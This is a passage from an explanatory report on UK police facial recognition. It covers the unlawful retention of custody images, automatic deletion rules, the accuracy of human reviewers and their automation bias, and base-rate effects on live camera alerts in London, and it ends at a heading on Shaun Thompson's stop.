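In 2023, police were still telling Fraser Sampson, a later commissioner, that the database could not delete images in bulk. He replied that this "can't possibly be a defence because you built it", Infosecurity Magazine reported. Sampson estimated that well over 3 million photographs showed people who were never charged. Brian Plastow, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, referred to "hundreds of thousands" of unlawfully held images, according to Computer Weekly. The gap between these estimates is part of the problem, because police cannot count images they cannot identify. Sampson made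 that point in Liberty Investigates' *Police are unlawfully storing personal data of suspects after they’re cleared*, after raising data protection problems in 17 inspections over two years.

#### What checking every image would cost

Suppose that a clerk needs two minutes to look up the case behind an image and record a decision. For 19 million images, the work would take

19,000,000 × 2 ÷ 60 ≈ 633,000 hours,

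or about 317 working years of 2,000 hours each. Divided among the 43 territorial forces of England and Wales, that is about seven people each for a year. At an assumed £25 an hour, the total cost would be about £16 million. If the clerk had to search a separate court system and needed ten minutes, it would be about £79 million.

The Home Office was right that a manual review would be expensive, but the work could have been spread over years. At two minutes an image, a team of 30 would need about 10.5 years to review 19 million images. If such a team had started soon after the ruling, it could have been close to finishing when Sampson complained in 2023. The stronger objection is that police keep making arrests and taking new photographs, so they will need another review later unless they change how they store them.

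#### The position in 2026

Computer Weekly's *UK police continue to hold millions of custody images unlawfully* reports a warning from the next commissioner, Tony Eastaugh, that police could still use the unlawfully kept images for facial recognition. The data protection regulator has said that forces can show a lawful origin for the images on their live watchlists. It did not answer when Computer Weekly asked what stops forces from including unlawfully held custody images. In November 2026, police inspectors again found custody images that forces should have deleted, according to Bot Mutiny.

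In September 2026 the High Court ruled against Warwickshire Police for refusing to delete a record of an allegation against an autistic boy, who was eight at the time of the incident. The refusal misapplied the guidance, breached Article 8 and amounted to disability discrimination, according to the Administrative Court Blog's *The limits of police record retention* (2026). Although the case concerned a written record rather than a photograph, it shows that police must justify keeping a particular person's record. The boy's family had to go to court to enforce this.

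On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) sets out plans for specific police powers and duties and an independent body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards. These plans are not yet law, and fourteen years after the ruling, an unconvicted person in England and Wales still cannot count on the police to delete their photograph automatically.

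### Deleting by rule

The lasting remedy is to link each photograph to the arrest that produced it and let software apply the deletion rule. The Home Office told the UK Parliament committee that British police DNA and fingerprint records already carry a unique number for each case and link to its outcome, so a program can identify people who were not convicted. The 2017 review recommended that future systems for storing photographs include court and prosecution data.

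For custody photographs, the process could work as follows:

1. The custody system attaches the arrest number to the photograph, its template and every copy.
2. When the case ends, the court or prosecution system sends the outcome under the same number.
3. If there is no conviction, the software sets a deletion date. An officer who wants to keep the image must give a reason, a name and a new date.
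4. On that date, the software deletes the photograph and template from local systems, the national database and any watchlist. A template left behind would still let police find the person.
5. Staff investigate cases with a missing or contradictory outcome.

People then deal only with the exceptions. If 1% of 19 million images needed a two-minute check, the work would take about three working years instead of 317. However, the rule is only as reliable as the case outcomes it uses. If courts fail to report acquittals, innocent people's photographs will stay in the gallery, so a person should review any case that has no outcome after a set period.

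Old photographs without a usable case number are harder to deal with. Sampson described a plan to move every image that police could lawfully keep to a new database and delete the rest. This would rightly require police to have a reason for keeping an image, rather than for deleting it. They would lose some images they had a right to keep, but only where they could not show that right.

Scotland shows that a deletion rule can work. The Home Office review reports that Scottish police add a photograph to the national criminal history system only after a charge, and remove it from there and from the Police National Database within six months if the case ends without a conviction. The system is weaker for convicted people, and the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* recommends a ban on keeping their data indefinitely without periodic review.

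#### What police lose by deleting

Police lose some leads when custody photographs are deleted. In one case from the 2017 review, police had arrested a man for immigration offences without charging him and destroyed his fingerprints and DNA. When they later arrested him for growing cannabis, he gave a false name, but a search of the custody photographs identified him. An automatic deletion rule would probably have removed that photograph too.

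The review's examples are all successes, though, and don't show how many innocent people's photographs police must keep to solve one such case. Keeping the photographs also exposes those people to false matches. Thames Valley Police wrongly matched Alvi Choudhury to a man wanted for burglary. According to Iain Gould's *Big Brother can't watch what he can't see* (2026), Choudhury's photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. If police had deleted the photograph when they released him, the software could not have returned it.

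Deletion also makes reviewers' work easier. Removing 3 million of 19 million images would cut the average number of false candidates by about 16% if those images were typical.

### Poor images

Police may lawfully keep a photograph that is too poor to search. Jacques (2025), in *Poor quality custody photos could lead to crimes not being detected*, reports that the Scottish commissioner found a "sizeable proportion" of custody images taken between 2019 and 2024 unsuitable for face searches. Scottish police ran 3,813 searches of the national database in 2023–24, and 98% of searches produced no possible lead, according to the commissioner's annual update (Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, 2025). Poor custody images are only part of the explanation, because some probe images are also poor and some show people who are not in the database.

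A bad photograph can expose the person in it to a false match that better lighting would have prevented, and it gives a reviewer less detail with which to rule that person out. In an identity scheme, a poor scan can instead prevent the holder from being verified. India's government acknowledges that old age and manual labour can wear down fingerprints until verification fails. Older people and manual labourers may be especially dependent on the services that require verification.

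The best time to check image quality is at capture, while the person is still present and a second photograph takes seconds. Practice varied widely among the police forces that the Home Office studied for its 2017 review. One audited its images centrally every day, and another retrained staff whose pictures fell below the standard. The review attributed Leicestershire Police's higher success rate on its local search system to greater control over the quality of the stored images.

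### Leaks

Any image that an organisation keeps can be stolen. In July 2025 Tea, a US app on which women share warnings about men they have dated, disclosed that intruders had accessed about 72,000 images, including about 13,000 selfies and identity documents that users had submitted to verify their accounts. Tea's privacy policy had promised to delete verification pictures immediately after the check, but the company had kept older ones in a storage system it no longer used for new members. Some of the pictures soon appeared on an online forum. Deleting the verification pictures on time would have protected those users even though the storage was insecure.

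Leaking a selfie next to an identity document is especially harmful because the image ties a face to a name. Anyone who has it can use a face search engine to look for other pictures of the same person, or try to pass an identity check as that person. Storing only templates reduces the risk but does not remove it, since researchers have reconstructed recognisable faces from templates.

Police databases are also at risk of misuse by their own users. At the time of the 2017 review, more than 8,000 people were licensed to use the Police National Database, and about 50 agencies searched it. The system recorded every search under the user's name, which lets an auditor trace misuse afterwards but not recover a photograph that someone has already copied.

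## Comparing the faces the software returns

After a search, a reviewer has to decide whether any of the returned faces belongs to the person in the probe. People are much less accurate with strangers' faces than with friends' faces, but most expect to do well because they recognise their friends without effort. Searching a large gallery makes the task harder because it returns the strangers who look most like the person in the probe. Reviewers catch many false matches, but how many depends on who they are, what the screen shows them, how long they have and which software returned the faces.

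### Comparing feature by feature

Forensic practitioners recommend morphological analysis, in which the reviewer compares two faces one feature at a time. OSAC's *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022), a proposed US forensic standard, describes four steps:

1. Analysis: the reviewer studies each image and decides whether it shows enough detail to compare.
2. Comparison: the reviewer notes similarities and differences, feature by feature.
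3. Evaluation: the reviewer weighs these observations and reaches an opinion.
4. Verification: a second examiner reviews the opinion or repeats the analysis independently.

A checklist discourages the reviewer from stopping at the first resemblance. The current one is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Facial Image Comparison Feature List for Morphological Analysis* (2026), which requires reviewers to use every listed feature that is visible. The 2018 edition had 18 components, including the head outline, ears, nose, jawline, facial lines, scars and alterations.

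Suppose a shop camera shows a man with a beard and a notch in his left ear lobe, and the top candidate is a bearded man in a four-year-old custody photograph. The beards are weak evidence of a match because many men have one. If the ear lobe is intact in the custody photograph, the reviewer must consider whether an injury in the past four years could explain the difference. A mole visible only in the custody photograph may have been lost in the blur of the camera still. A difference rules out the candidate only if neither the images nor the passage of time can explain it. OSAC has drafted guidance on which adult features stay stable, but it is based mainly on expert consensus and does not cover children.

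OSAC advises reviewers not to measure distances and angles on the face, because lens, pose and camera distance all change them. It allows reviewers to overlay one image on the other only as an aid, and only if both come from the same viewpoint. It also advises against labels such as "round face" or "Roman nose", because different people apply them differently. In an earlier draft, OSAC stressed that an overall impression of likeness "is not a method".

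At ten minutes a face, the full procedure would take more than three hours for 20 candidates, so in practice reviewers dismiss most of a list at a glance and examine the few that remain. The American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS) acknowledges that there may be no time for a full comparison in a traffic stop or a passport check.

### Why people overrate themselves

People learn how a face varies with lighting, mood and hairstyle by seeing it many times. A reviewer who has only two photographs of a stranger has to guess whether a difference comes from the person or the picture. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) reports that the average person gets 10–30% of judgements wrong on tests with unfamiliar faces. Some people are almost perfect, while others barely do better than guessing. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face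 Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) cites error rates of up to 20% even with sharp, evenly lit pictures of people in similar poses.

Years of experience do not necessarily make people better at comparing faces. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports a test in which Australian passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. On a further test they did no better than students, and their accuracy was unrelated to their experience or training.

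People trust their own ability to compare faces more than these results justify. In an experiment reported in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), 73% of one group said they trusted themselves to identify a person. In other groups, 56% said they trusted a computer to do it and 53% trusted another human. The first group then got about a quarter of the face pairs wrong.

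### Stricter thresholds leave harder faces

Most experiments use face pairs that researchers chose. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*, instead used false matches made by current commercial software. They used four algorithms to compare passport-style photographs of 2,087 people. Each algorithm missed at most 1% of true matches at every setting in the study.

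For each algorithm, they sorted the pairs of different people into three bands. The loosest band held pairs that would pass a threshold set for a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 but fail one set for 1 in 10,000. The strictest held pairs that would pass at 1 in 100,000 but fail at 1 in 1,000,000. They took the three highest-scoring pairs from each band and added three pairs that each showed the same person.

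Each of 801 untrained volunteers judged the 12 pairs from one algorithm on a seven-point scale, from "absolutely certain" that the people were different to "absolutely certain" that they were the same. The volunteers had no time limit, and most finished within about ten minutes. Edakoth and colleagues counted "not sure" as a rejection.

The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the loosest band and 21% from the strictest. They accepted only 67% of the true pairs. Edakoth and colleagues had chosen the pairs so that every true pair had a higher similarity score than every false one, which means software with a threshold between them would have made no errors here. Even so, the contrast shows how differently people and software can judge a likeness.

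#### Differences between algorithms

Edakoth and colleagues report each group's performance as two numbers from signal detection theory, a standard way to separate skill from caution. If reviewers accept a share T of true pairs and a share F of false ones, then

d′ = z(T) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(T) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A higher d′ means the reviewers are better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. A higher c means they are more inclined to answer "different". Rearranging gives z(F) = −(c + d′/2). For the strictest band, d′ was 1.24 and c was 0.18, so z(F) is −0.80, which corresponds to 21%. The same calculation gives approximate figures for each algorithm.

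| Algorithm | False matches accepted, loosest band | Middle band | Strictest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| B | 7% | 11% | 24% |
| C | 11% | 11% | 29% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 17% |
| All four | 8.5% | 10% | 21% |

In the strictest band, reviewers accepted nearly twice as many of algorithm C's false matches as of A's or D's. A buyer who looked only at accuracy tests would have seen little difference between the four algorithms. Edakoth and colleagues conclude that agencies relying on human review should also test how easily people catch each product's mistakes.

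#### Limits of the experiment

The test used many volunteers but few pairs of faces. Each algorithm's result in each band is based on three pairs, and some pairs appeared in more than one set. The strictest band contained only nine different false matches across all four algorithms, and the 67% figure comes from six true pairs. One unusually convincing pair of lookalikes could account for much of the gap between two products. A buyer should repeat the test with many more pairs before using the results to choose a product.

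Other features of the design affect the error rates in different directions. Edakoth and colleagues took the hardest pairs in each band, so the average false match in a band would fool fewer people. Because three-quarters of the pairs were false, volunteers may also have become readier to answer "different". On the other hand, the photographs were much better than a typical camera still, and the volunteers saw no score or decision from the algorithm. A gallery of millions would also contain closer lookalikes than a collection of 2,087 people from which the researchers had removed twins.

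### How many errors get past a reviewer

False matches that pass a stricter threshold are more convincing, but there are far fewer of them. Suppose the software makes 10 million comparisons between different people, and reviewers accept 8.5%, 10% and 21% of false matches from the three bands. The table also uses 21% for the very few pairs above the strictest band, though the true rate is probably higher.

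| False match rate | False matches sent to reviewers | Wrongly accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | about 876 | 8.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | about 111 | 11% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | about 21 | 21% |

Tightening the threshold a hundredfold cuts the errors that get past the reviewers by a factor of about 42. So if the gallery is fixed, the difficulty of the remaining faces is not a reason to loosen the threshold.

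Searching a gallery of 10,000 faces at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 returns ten false candidates on average, as does searching a gallery of 1 million at 1 in 100,000. At the rates in the table, reviewers would wrongly accept about 0.9 of the ten from the small gallery and 2.1 of the ten from the large one. A manager who tightened the threshold as the gallery grew could therefore keep the workload steady, but reviewers would make more than twice as many mistakes.

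The value of a review also depends on how many of the flagged pairs are true. Take 1,000 pairs from the strict setting, of which 100 are true. A reviewer who accepts 67% of true pairs and 21% of false ones approves 67 true matches and 189 false ones. About 74% of the approved matches are wrong, down from 90% before the review. An investigator who takes "confirmed by a reviewer" to mean "probably right" would still be badly misled.

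If 900 of the 1,000 pairs were true matches, the same reviewer would accept 603 of them and 21 of the 100 false ones, so only 3% of the accepted matches would be wrong. But the reviewer would also reject 297 true matches while removing 79 false ones. Rejecting that many true matches may be worthwhile before an arrest but not in a search for missing children.

### Candidate lists

Reviewers of a retrospective search usually see a list of faces and know that the person they are looking for may not be on it. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists from a system that the Australian Passport Office used to find applicants who already held a passport under another name. The software searched more than 1 million passport photographs for each applicant and returned the eight most similar faces. In half of the lists,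 the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with another photograph of the applicant, typically taken six to ten years earlier. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the applicant or say that the applicant was absent.

| Group | People tested | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review lists among other duties | 24 | 48.1% |
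| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "absent" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the passport staff, but would have found no duplicates. The staff checked about 60 lists a day in their normal work and had been in the job for eight years on average. Their individual scores ranged from 20% to 85% and were unrelated to length of service.

The examiners missed the applicant as often as everyone else did, but they picked the wrong person less often, whether or not the applicant was on the list. Avoiding wrong picks is the more valuable skill for a police force, because its worst mistake is to pursue an innocent person.

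In a separate experiment by White and colleagues, 36 students with no time limit judged 45.1% of the lists for adults correctly and 39.0% of those for children, even though less time had passed since the children's earlier photographs were taken. Young faces change quickly, so an agency that searches for missing children needs reviewers it has tested on children's faces.

The experiment also produced indirect evidence that larger galleries make review harder. Participants did better on non-white applicants (52.3% correct) than on white ones (48.1%), although earlier studies had led the researchers to expect the opposite. One explanation they offer is that about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had a larger pool of potential lookalikes for white applicants. They did not design the experiment to test this, and the software may instead have handled the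 groups differently.

White and colleagues estimated that errors of this size would halve the accuracy that such systems achieved in benchmark tests without human reviewers. The software dates from before deep learning transformed the field, but the finding about reviewers is still relevant because people have not become better at comparing faces since 2015. The job may even have become harder, since Edakoth and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that newer algorithms can present reviewers with more difficult faces.

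### Rare cases and long sessions

In most experiments, half of the faces match. At work, either matches or non-matches are often rare, and people tend to miss what they seldom see. White and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. An officer who checks 60 lists a day would meet a fraudulent applicant about once every seven working days, even if the software always put the earlier photograph on the list. The researchers warn that detection may be substantially worse in such conditions than in their test, citing a laboratory study of identity checks in which people became worse at spotting impostors when only 10% of the cards belonged to someone else.

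The danger for innocent people is greatest where nearly all the matches are true, because a wrong face is then rare. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) found in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users* that an algorithm helped people spot rare mismatches, although it also swayed their judgement. This help is of little use when the algorithm has made the mistake that the reviewer is supposed to catch.

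Tiredness has a similar effect. According to Fysh and Bindemann, people become considerably worse at spotting mismatches over a single long session, and also under time pressure. An agency can shorten the sessions and give staff other work in between, but if each person compares faces for only half the day, it needs twice as many trained people. To judge whether the extra staff are worth the cost, the agency could test people on pairs whose answers it already knows and compare their error rates at the start and end of a shift.

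### What the software's answer does to a reviewer

Howard and colleagues tested automation bias by showing people a supposed earlier decision about whether two faces matched. They gave 376 volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces, half of them true matches, and later excluded 33 who failed an easy check with celebrities. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" on green or "different people" on orange, and were told it came from a computer or from a human. Each pair was labeled "same" for half of these volunteers and "different" for the other half, so the labels gave no useful information.

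| What the volunteer saw | False matches accepted | True matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| No label | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels hardly changed the volunteers' average accuracy or their ability to tell true pairs from false ones, but they did change how much resemblance the volunteers required before answering "same". Borderline answers moved a full step on the scale, such as from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces belonged to one person. Every pair on a reviewer's screen carries an implied "same" label because the software has returned it as a possible match, but an agency that measured only overall accuracy would not notice the effect.

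The volunteers distrusted human decisions more often than the computer's, but followed both equally. A second reviewer who can see the first reviewer's answer is therefore open to the same influence as one who can see the software's answer.

Warnings do not remove the bias. In the experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, the labels were right 60% of the time, wrong 20% and "unresolved" 20%. People followed the labels even when told to ignore them, as Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) recount in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. In their own experiment, people relied more on the algorithm when they were in a hurry. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found a stronger effect when masks hid part of the face. In a street, a reviewer usually has only a few seconds and a partly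 covered face to judge, so both effects apply.

People also overrule the software when it is right. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, found that people did better with the software's help than without it but consistently worse than the software alone. In one version, the software made mistakes only on pairs that more than 89% of unaided people judge correctly. Participants often accepted even these mistakes, and they rejected many of the software's correct answers.

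### Choosing the reviewers

Reviewers' ability to compare faces varies so much that selecting them by ability is probably the easiest remedy. The candidate-list test that White and colleagues used took about 40 minutes, so testing 50 employees would take about 33 working hours, less than one person's week. The test would identify those who should not be making these decisions.

Super-recognisers are people with an exceptional natural talent for faces. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) tested seven of them and compared their results with those of earlier groups.

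| Group | Difficult pairs | Candidate lists |
|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers | 97% | 76% |
| Forensic examiners | 90% | 69% |
| Students | 82% | 46% |

The differences between super-recognisers and examiners were not statistically significant, but the groups were small. Even the best group made the wrong decision on about a quarter of the lists. *Selecting police super-recognisers* (2023) reports that police officers chosen for their ability to recognise faces also performed better than students on difficult tests that used lookalikes picked by software.

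The label "super-recogniser" guarantees little. Bate, Portch and Mestry (2021), in *When two fields collide*, complain that researchers define and identify super-recognisers inconsistently. An agency should therefore ask for scores on the kind of task the person will do, and test people twice, because the top scorer on any single test was probably a little lucky. Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018), in *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, prepared two versions of a candidate-list test for choosing passport staff, each with 80 application photographs.

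The average score also doesn't show how confident people were in their answers. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found that examiners used the whole seven-point scale and agreed with one another more, while super-recognisers' answers clustered at the confident ends. An investigator who receives a "maybe" from an examiner knows to look for other evidence, but one who receives a confident wrong answer has no such warning.

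Selecting reviewers for skill with faces may have a drawback. The University of Notre Dame's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* (2026) describes a study of 4,000 people in which those with more natural skill agreed at least 15% more often with algorithms about how similar two faces were. This is mostly a good sign, since the algorithms are usually right. But a reviewer who judges similarity as the software does may also share its mistakes, so selection tests should include plenty of false matches from the agency's own software.

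Strict selection also leaves fewer people to do the work. If an agency lets only the best 10 of its 50 employees review faces, it has to send them a fifth as many pairs or wait longer for the answers.

### Training and time

Trained examiners are clearly better than untrained people at comparing faces. In 2018, NIST and three universities tested 184 participants on 20 very difficult pairs: 87 facial comparison professionals, 13 super-recognisers, 53 fingerprint examiners and 31 students. The students' average error rate was over 30% and the professionals' was under 10%, and nine of the 87 professionals got the highest possible score, according to Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes* (2018). In *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face Identification* (2025), 61 examiners and 39 professional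 teams also did better than untrained people at matching a masked face to an unmasked one.

These comparisons do not show that a course would turn an average employee into an examiner. People who are good with faces may be more likely to become examiners and stay in the job, and examiners also learn from colleagues over years. The benefit of a course also depends heavily on what it teaches. White and colleagues point out that earlier tests found some recommended methods ineffective. There is better evidence for two inexpensive measures. Beginners can become more accurate when they are told which features to concentrate on, as Edakoth and colleagues note, and people can also improve when they are told after each decision whether they were right. Reviewers rarely get that feedback in ordinary casework, because nobody tells them when they have wrongly rejected a suspect.

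Reviewers also need time on each case to apply their training. Examiners outperform students most clearly when they can look for longer and the images are good. In forensic work, they may spend weeks or months on a comparison. Reviewers trained in feature comparison cannot use the method if their agency expects a decision every minute. Allowing ten minutes a pair instead would require ten times as many reviewers or a tenth as many pairs.

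### Hiding the score

Removing the software's score and any "match" label from the screen adds no reviewing time. At the rates Howard and colleagues measured, a reviewer would wrongly accept 225 of the 900 false pairs in the earlier example with a "same person" label and 171 without one. Without the label, the reviewer would also accept two fewer of the 100 true pairs. The real benefit is probably smaller, because reviewers know that the software chose every face they see.

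The order of a candidate list also reveals how the software ranked the faces. An agency can hide the ranking by shuffling the faces, as White and colleagues did in their experiments. Adding a few low-scoring faces would give reviewers less reason to assume that every candidate scored highly, though each added face takes time to reject.

The software's score is often better information than the reviewer's impression. It makes sense to reveal the score after the reviewer has recorded an opinion. The record then shows whether the reviewer changed their mind, and the agency can measure how often those changes were improvements.

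### A second reviewer

The AI Act's two-person rule requires separate verification, but only the workflow's design can keep the first reviewer's answer from influencing the second's. The second reviewer should not see the first one's decision, notes or name.

Of the 1,000 strict-setting pairs from before, 100 are true matches. If a match counted only when two reviewers both accepted it, and their errors were independent, they would accept 45 true matches and 40 false ones. Compared with one reviewer, false matches would fall from 189 to 40, but the pair would also miss 22 more true ones. In practice their errors would overlap, as in an earlier experiment that Howard and colleagues describe, where pairs of people did worse than they would have with independent errors. If the second reviewer accepted half of the false matches that the first had accepted, about 95 would remain.

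At ten minutes a pair, one reviewer needs 167 hours to compare the 1,000 pairs, and two reviewers need 333 hours in total. The agency can get the same result in about 209 hours by sending the second reviewer only the 256 pairs that the first accepted, since a rejection is final. The second reviewer would then know that a colleague had accepted every pair, which is the kind of hint that biases people. Mixing in some rejected pairs hides the hint but adds back some of the hours saved.

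Averaging is an alternative to giving each reviewer a veto. Each reviewer rates the pair on a scale, and the agency accepts the match if the average is high enough, so one person's mild doubt does not cancel another's well-founded certainty. In an experiment that NIST reported in 2015, the average of all the examiners' ratings had an accuracy of 0.997, where 1 is perfect. Few agencies could put every match before a panel of that size, but they could do so in the rare case where a face match is central.

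### Combining a person with the software

The 2018 experiment by NIST and its partners also included four algorithms, the best of which performed about as well as a highly trained professional. When the researchers averaged ratings, two examiners together did better than one, and one examiner combined with the best algorithm did better still. People and software evidently made somewhat different mistakes, so each could offset some of the other's.

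The advantage depends on the person. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 2018 data and an older test in which 73 people had 30 seconds to judge each of 84 pairs of faces. It measured accuracy as the chance that a pair showing the same person is rated higher than a pair showing different people, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. To combine a person's judgement with an algorithm's, it converted the person's rating and the algorithm's score to the same scale and averaged them.

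| Arrangement | Average accuracy, 84-pair test | Average accuracy, 20-pair test |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, paired at random | 0.946 | 0.874 |
| Two people, in the best possible pairing | 0.973 | 0.961 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Algorithm with every person | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Algorithm with selected people, otherwise alone | 0.969 | 0.975 |

On the 84-pair test, about a quarter of the combinations of a person and the algorithm were less accurate than the algorithm alone. On the 20-pair test, always adding a person made the average result worse. Combining helped when the person and the algorithm had similar accuracy, and the benefit shrank as the gap widened. A person less accurate than the algorithm could still improve the result, up to a gap of 0.092 on one test and 0.188 on the other.

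Phillips and colleagues found these cut-offs with the same data that they used to measure the benefit, which makes the selective arrangement look better than it is. The cut-off doubled from one test to the other, so an agency has to find its own. The algorithms date from 2015 to 2017, and as software improves, fewer people will be close enough to it in accuracy to help. The test pairs were a general mixture, whereas the reviewer in a large search sees only faces that the software has already rated as similar, so the software's score may add less to their judgement.

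If a reviewer is not good enough at comparing faces to help, the selective arrangement lets the algorithm decide alone. This gives the highest accuracy on the test but removes the human check, so nobody would review the false matches that the software rates most highly. An agency that needs a person to decide can instead send the case to a better reviewer, if it has tested its staff well enough to identify one.

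## Checking alerts from live cameras and phones

An officer who receives an alert in the street cannot pass it to a better reviewer, because the person in the picture is walking away. At an ordinary pace that person covers about 14 metres in ten seconds and more than 80 in a minute. An officer using a phone app has usually stopped the person before starting the search, so time is less of a problem, but the gallery can be far larger.

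### A live deployment step by step

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, adopted its current policy on live cameras in September 2024. Holgate and Farbey (2026) explain how the policy works in their High Court judgment, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*.

1. An officer applies in writing to use the cameras. The authorising officer may approve them only at a hotspot for crime or missing people, to protect an event or important infrastructure, or where intelligence suggests that a particular wanted person will appear. If a less intrusive method would work, the authorising officer must refuse.
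2. The force builds a watchlist for that deployment. At a crime hotspot it may include people wanted by the courts, people suspected of serious crimes or of the offences common in that place, and people under certain court orders.
3. The cameras scan everyone who passes. A trained operator watches the screen, on which the software blurs the faces of people who match nobody.
4. If a score reaches the threshold, the software sends an alert. Officers compare the camera image with the watchlist picture and consider whether something about the person, the system or the surroundings could have caused a false match.
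5. They decide whether to approach the person.
6. Before an arrest, search or detention, they look for other grounds, because the policy does not treat an alert as sufficient. If the person resists, an officer may make the arrest first and check afterwards.

The policy gives mixed guidance on the fifth step. An alert must not automatically lead to a stop, but the "general expectation" is that officers will approach the person.

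Between September 2024 and May 2025 the force ran 130 deployments and scanned 1,707,194 faces, or about 13,000 each time. The average watchlist had 15,537 entries. According to a statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, correct identifications averaged 0.06% of the watchlist, or about nine people per deployment.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose a million people pass the cameras and 50 of them are on the watchlist. The software finds 90% of those 50 and gives one false alert for every 10,000 other faces. It produces 45 correct alerts and about 100 wrong ones, so only 31% of the alerts are correct, even though the software correctly ignores 99.99% of people not on the list.

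If W wanted people pass and the software finds a share T of them, and if I other people pass and a share r of them set off a false alert, then the share of alerts that are correct is

W × T ÷ (W × T + I × r).

The table gives that share for a million passers-by when the software finds 90% of the wanted people.

| Wanted people who pass | One false alert per 10,000 faces | One per 100,000 | One per 300,000 |
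|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 82% | 98% | 99% |
| 50 | 31% | 82% | 93% |
| 5 | 4% | 31% | 57% |

A police force can make its alerts more trustworthy by placing cameras where wanted people are likely to pass, raising the threshold, or shortening the watchlist. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the Metropolitan Police's software, cutting the watchlist from 10,000 to 1,000 reduced false alerts from one per 6,000 faces to one per 60,000.

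When hardly any wanted people pass the cameras, every alert can be false even if the software's false alert rate is very low. This happened to British Transport Police, who patrol the railways. By June 2026 they had scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and received one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reported that by the end of September they had spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces. They still had only one false match, but no arrests had come directly from the technology.

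### What an officer can check in seconds

An officer can reject some alerts at a glance. The people in the two images may differ in sex or be decades apart in age, or the camera image may be too blurred to judge. The officer can also look at the person's height and build, which a cropped photograph does not show, and perhaps see a tattoo that the police record mentions.

An officer can't compare ears, scars and hairlines one by one in a few seconds, and in experiments people relied more on the software when they were in a hurry. Close relatives are especially hard to tell apart this quickly. To rule out a good lookalike, the officer usually needs a name, a document or a police record. These are much better evidence than a second look at the photographs, but the officer can seldom get them without stopping the person.

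### London's figures

The Metropolitan Police's latest annual report covers the year to September 2025, when the force's cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced 2,077 alerts, ten of them false. The alerts led to 962 arrests, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Fewer than half of the correct alerts ended in an arrest, but a correct alert does not always call for one. Some people on a watchlist are missing persons, and others turn out to be obeying the court order that put them there. SE Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports more than 3.5 million faces scanned and 1,010 arrests for the calendar year 2025.

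False alerts became much rarer after the force raised its threshold from 0.6 to 0.62 and then 0.64 in July 2024.

| Period | False alerts |
|---|---|
| 1 January to 10 September 2024 | one per 33,435 faces, or 2.1% of alerts |
| 11 September to 31 December 2024 | none in 453 alerts |
| 1 January to 10 October 2025 | 12 |

Four of the 12 false alerts in 2025 led to no contact between the police and the person. In the other eight, officers approached someone who was not on the watchlist. The officers' comparison before the stop therefore prevented at most a third of the possible wrong stops. Twelve cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that wrong stops were rare mainly because the software and its threshold produced few false alerts, rather than because officers caught the errors.

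The stricter threshold may also have made the software miss more wanted people. In the first period there was about one correct alert for every 720 faces, and in the year to September 2025 about one for every 1,500. The drop could also mean that fewer wanted people walked past. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because police delete each watchlist after the deployment, as Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues point out.

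Eight of the ten false alerts in the annual report were for Black people. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If the share was 50%, and everyone was equally likely to set off a false alert, eight or more out of ten would happen by chance about one time in 18. If it was 30%, that would happen about one time in 630. The watchlist matters too, because a Black passer-by has more faces to resemble if many of the people on it are Black. The force would have to publish the share of Black people among both those scanned and those on the watchlist before anyone could settle the question.

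### The stop of Shaun Thompson

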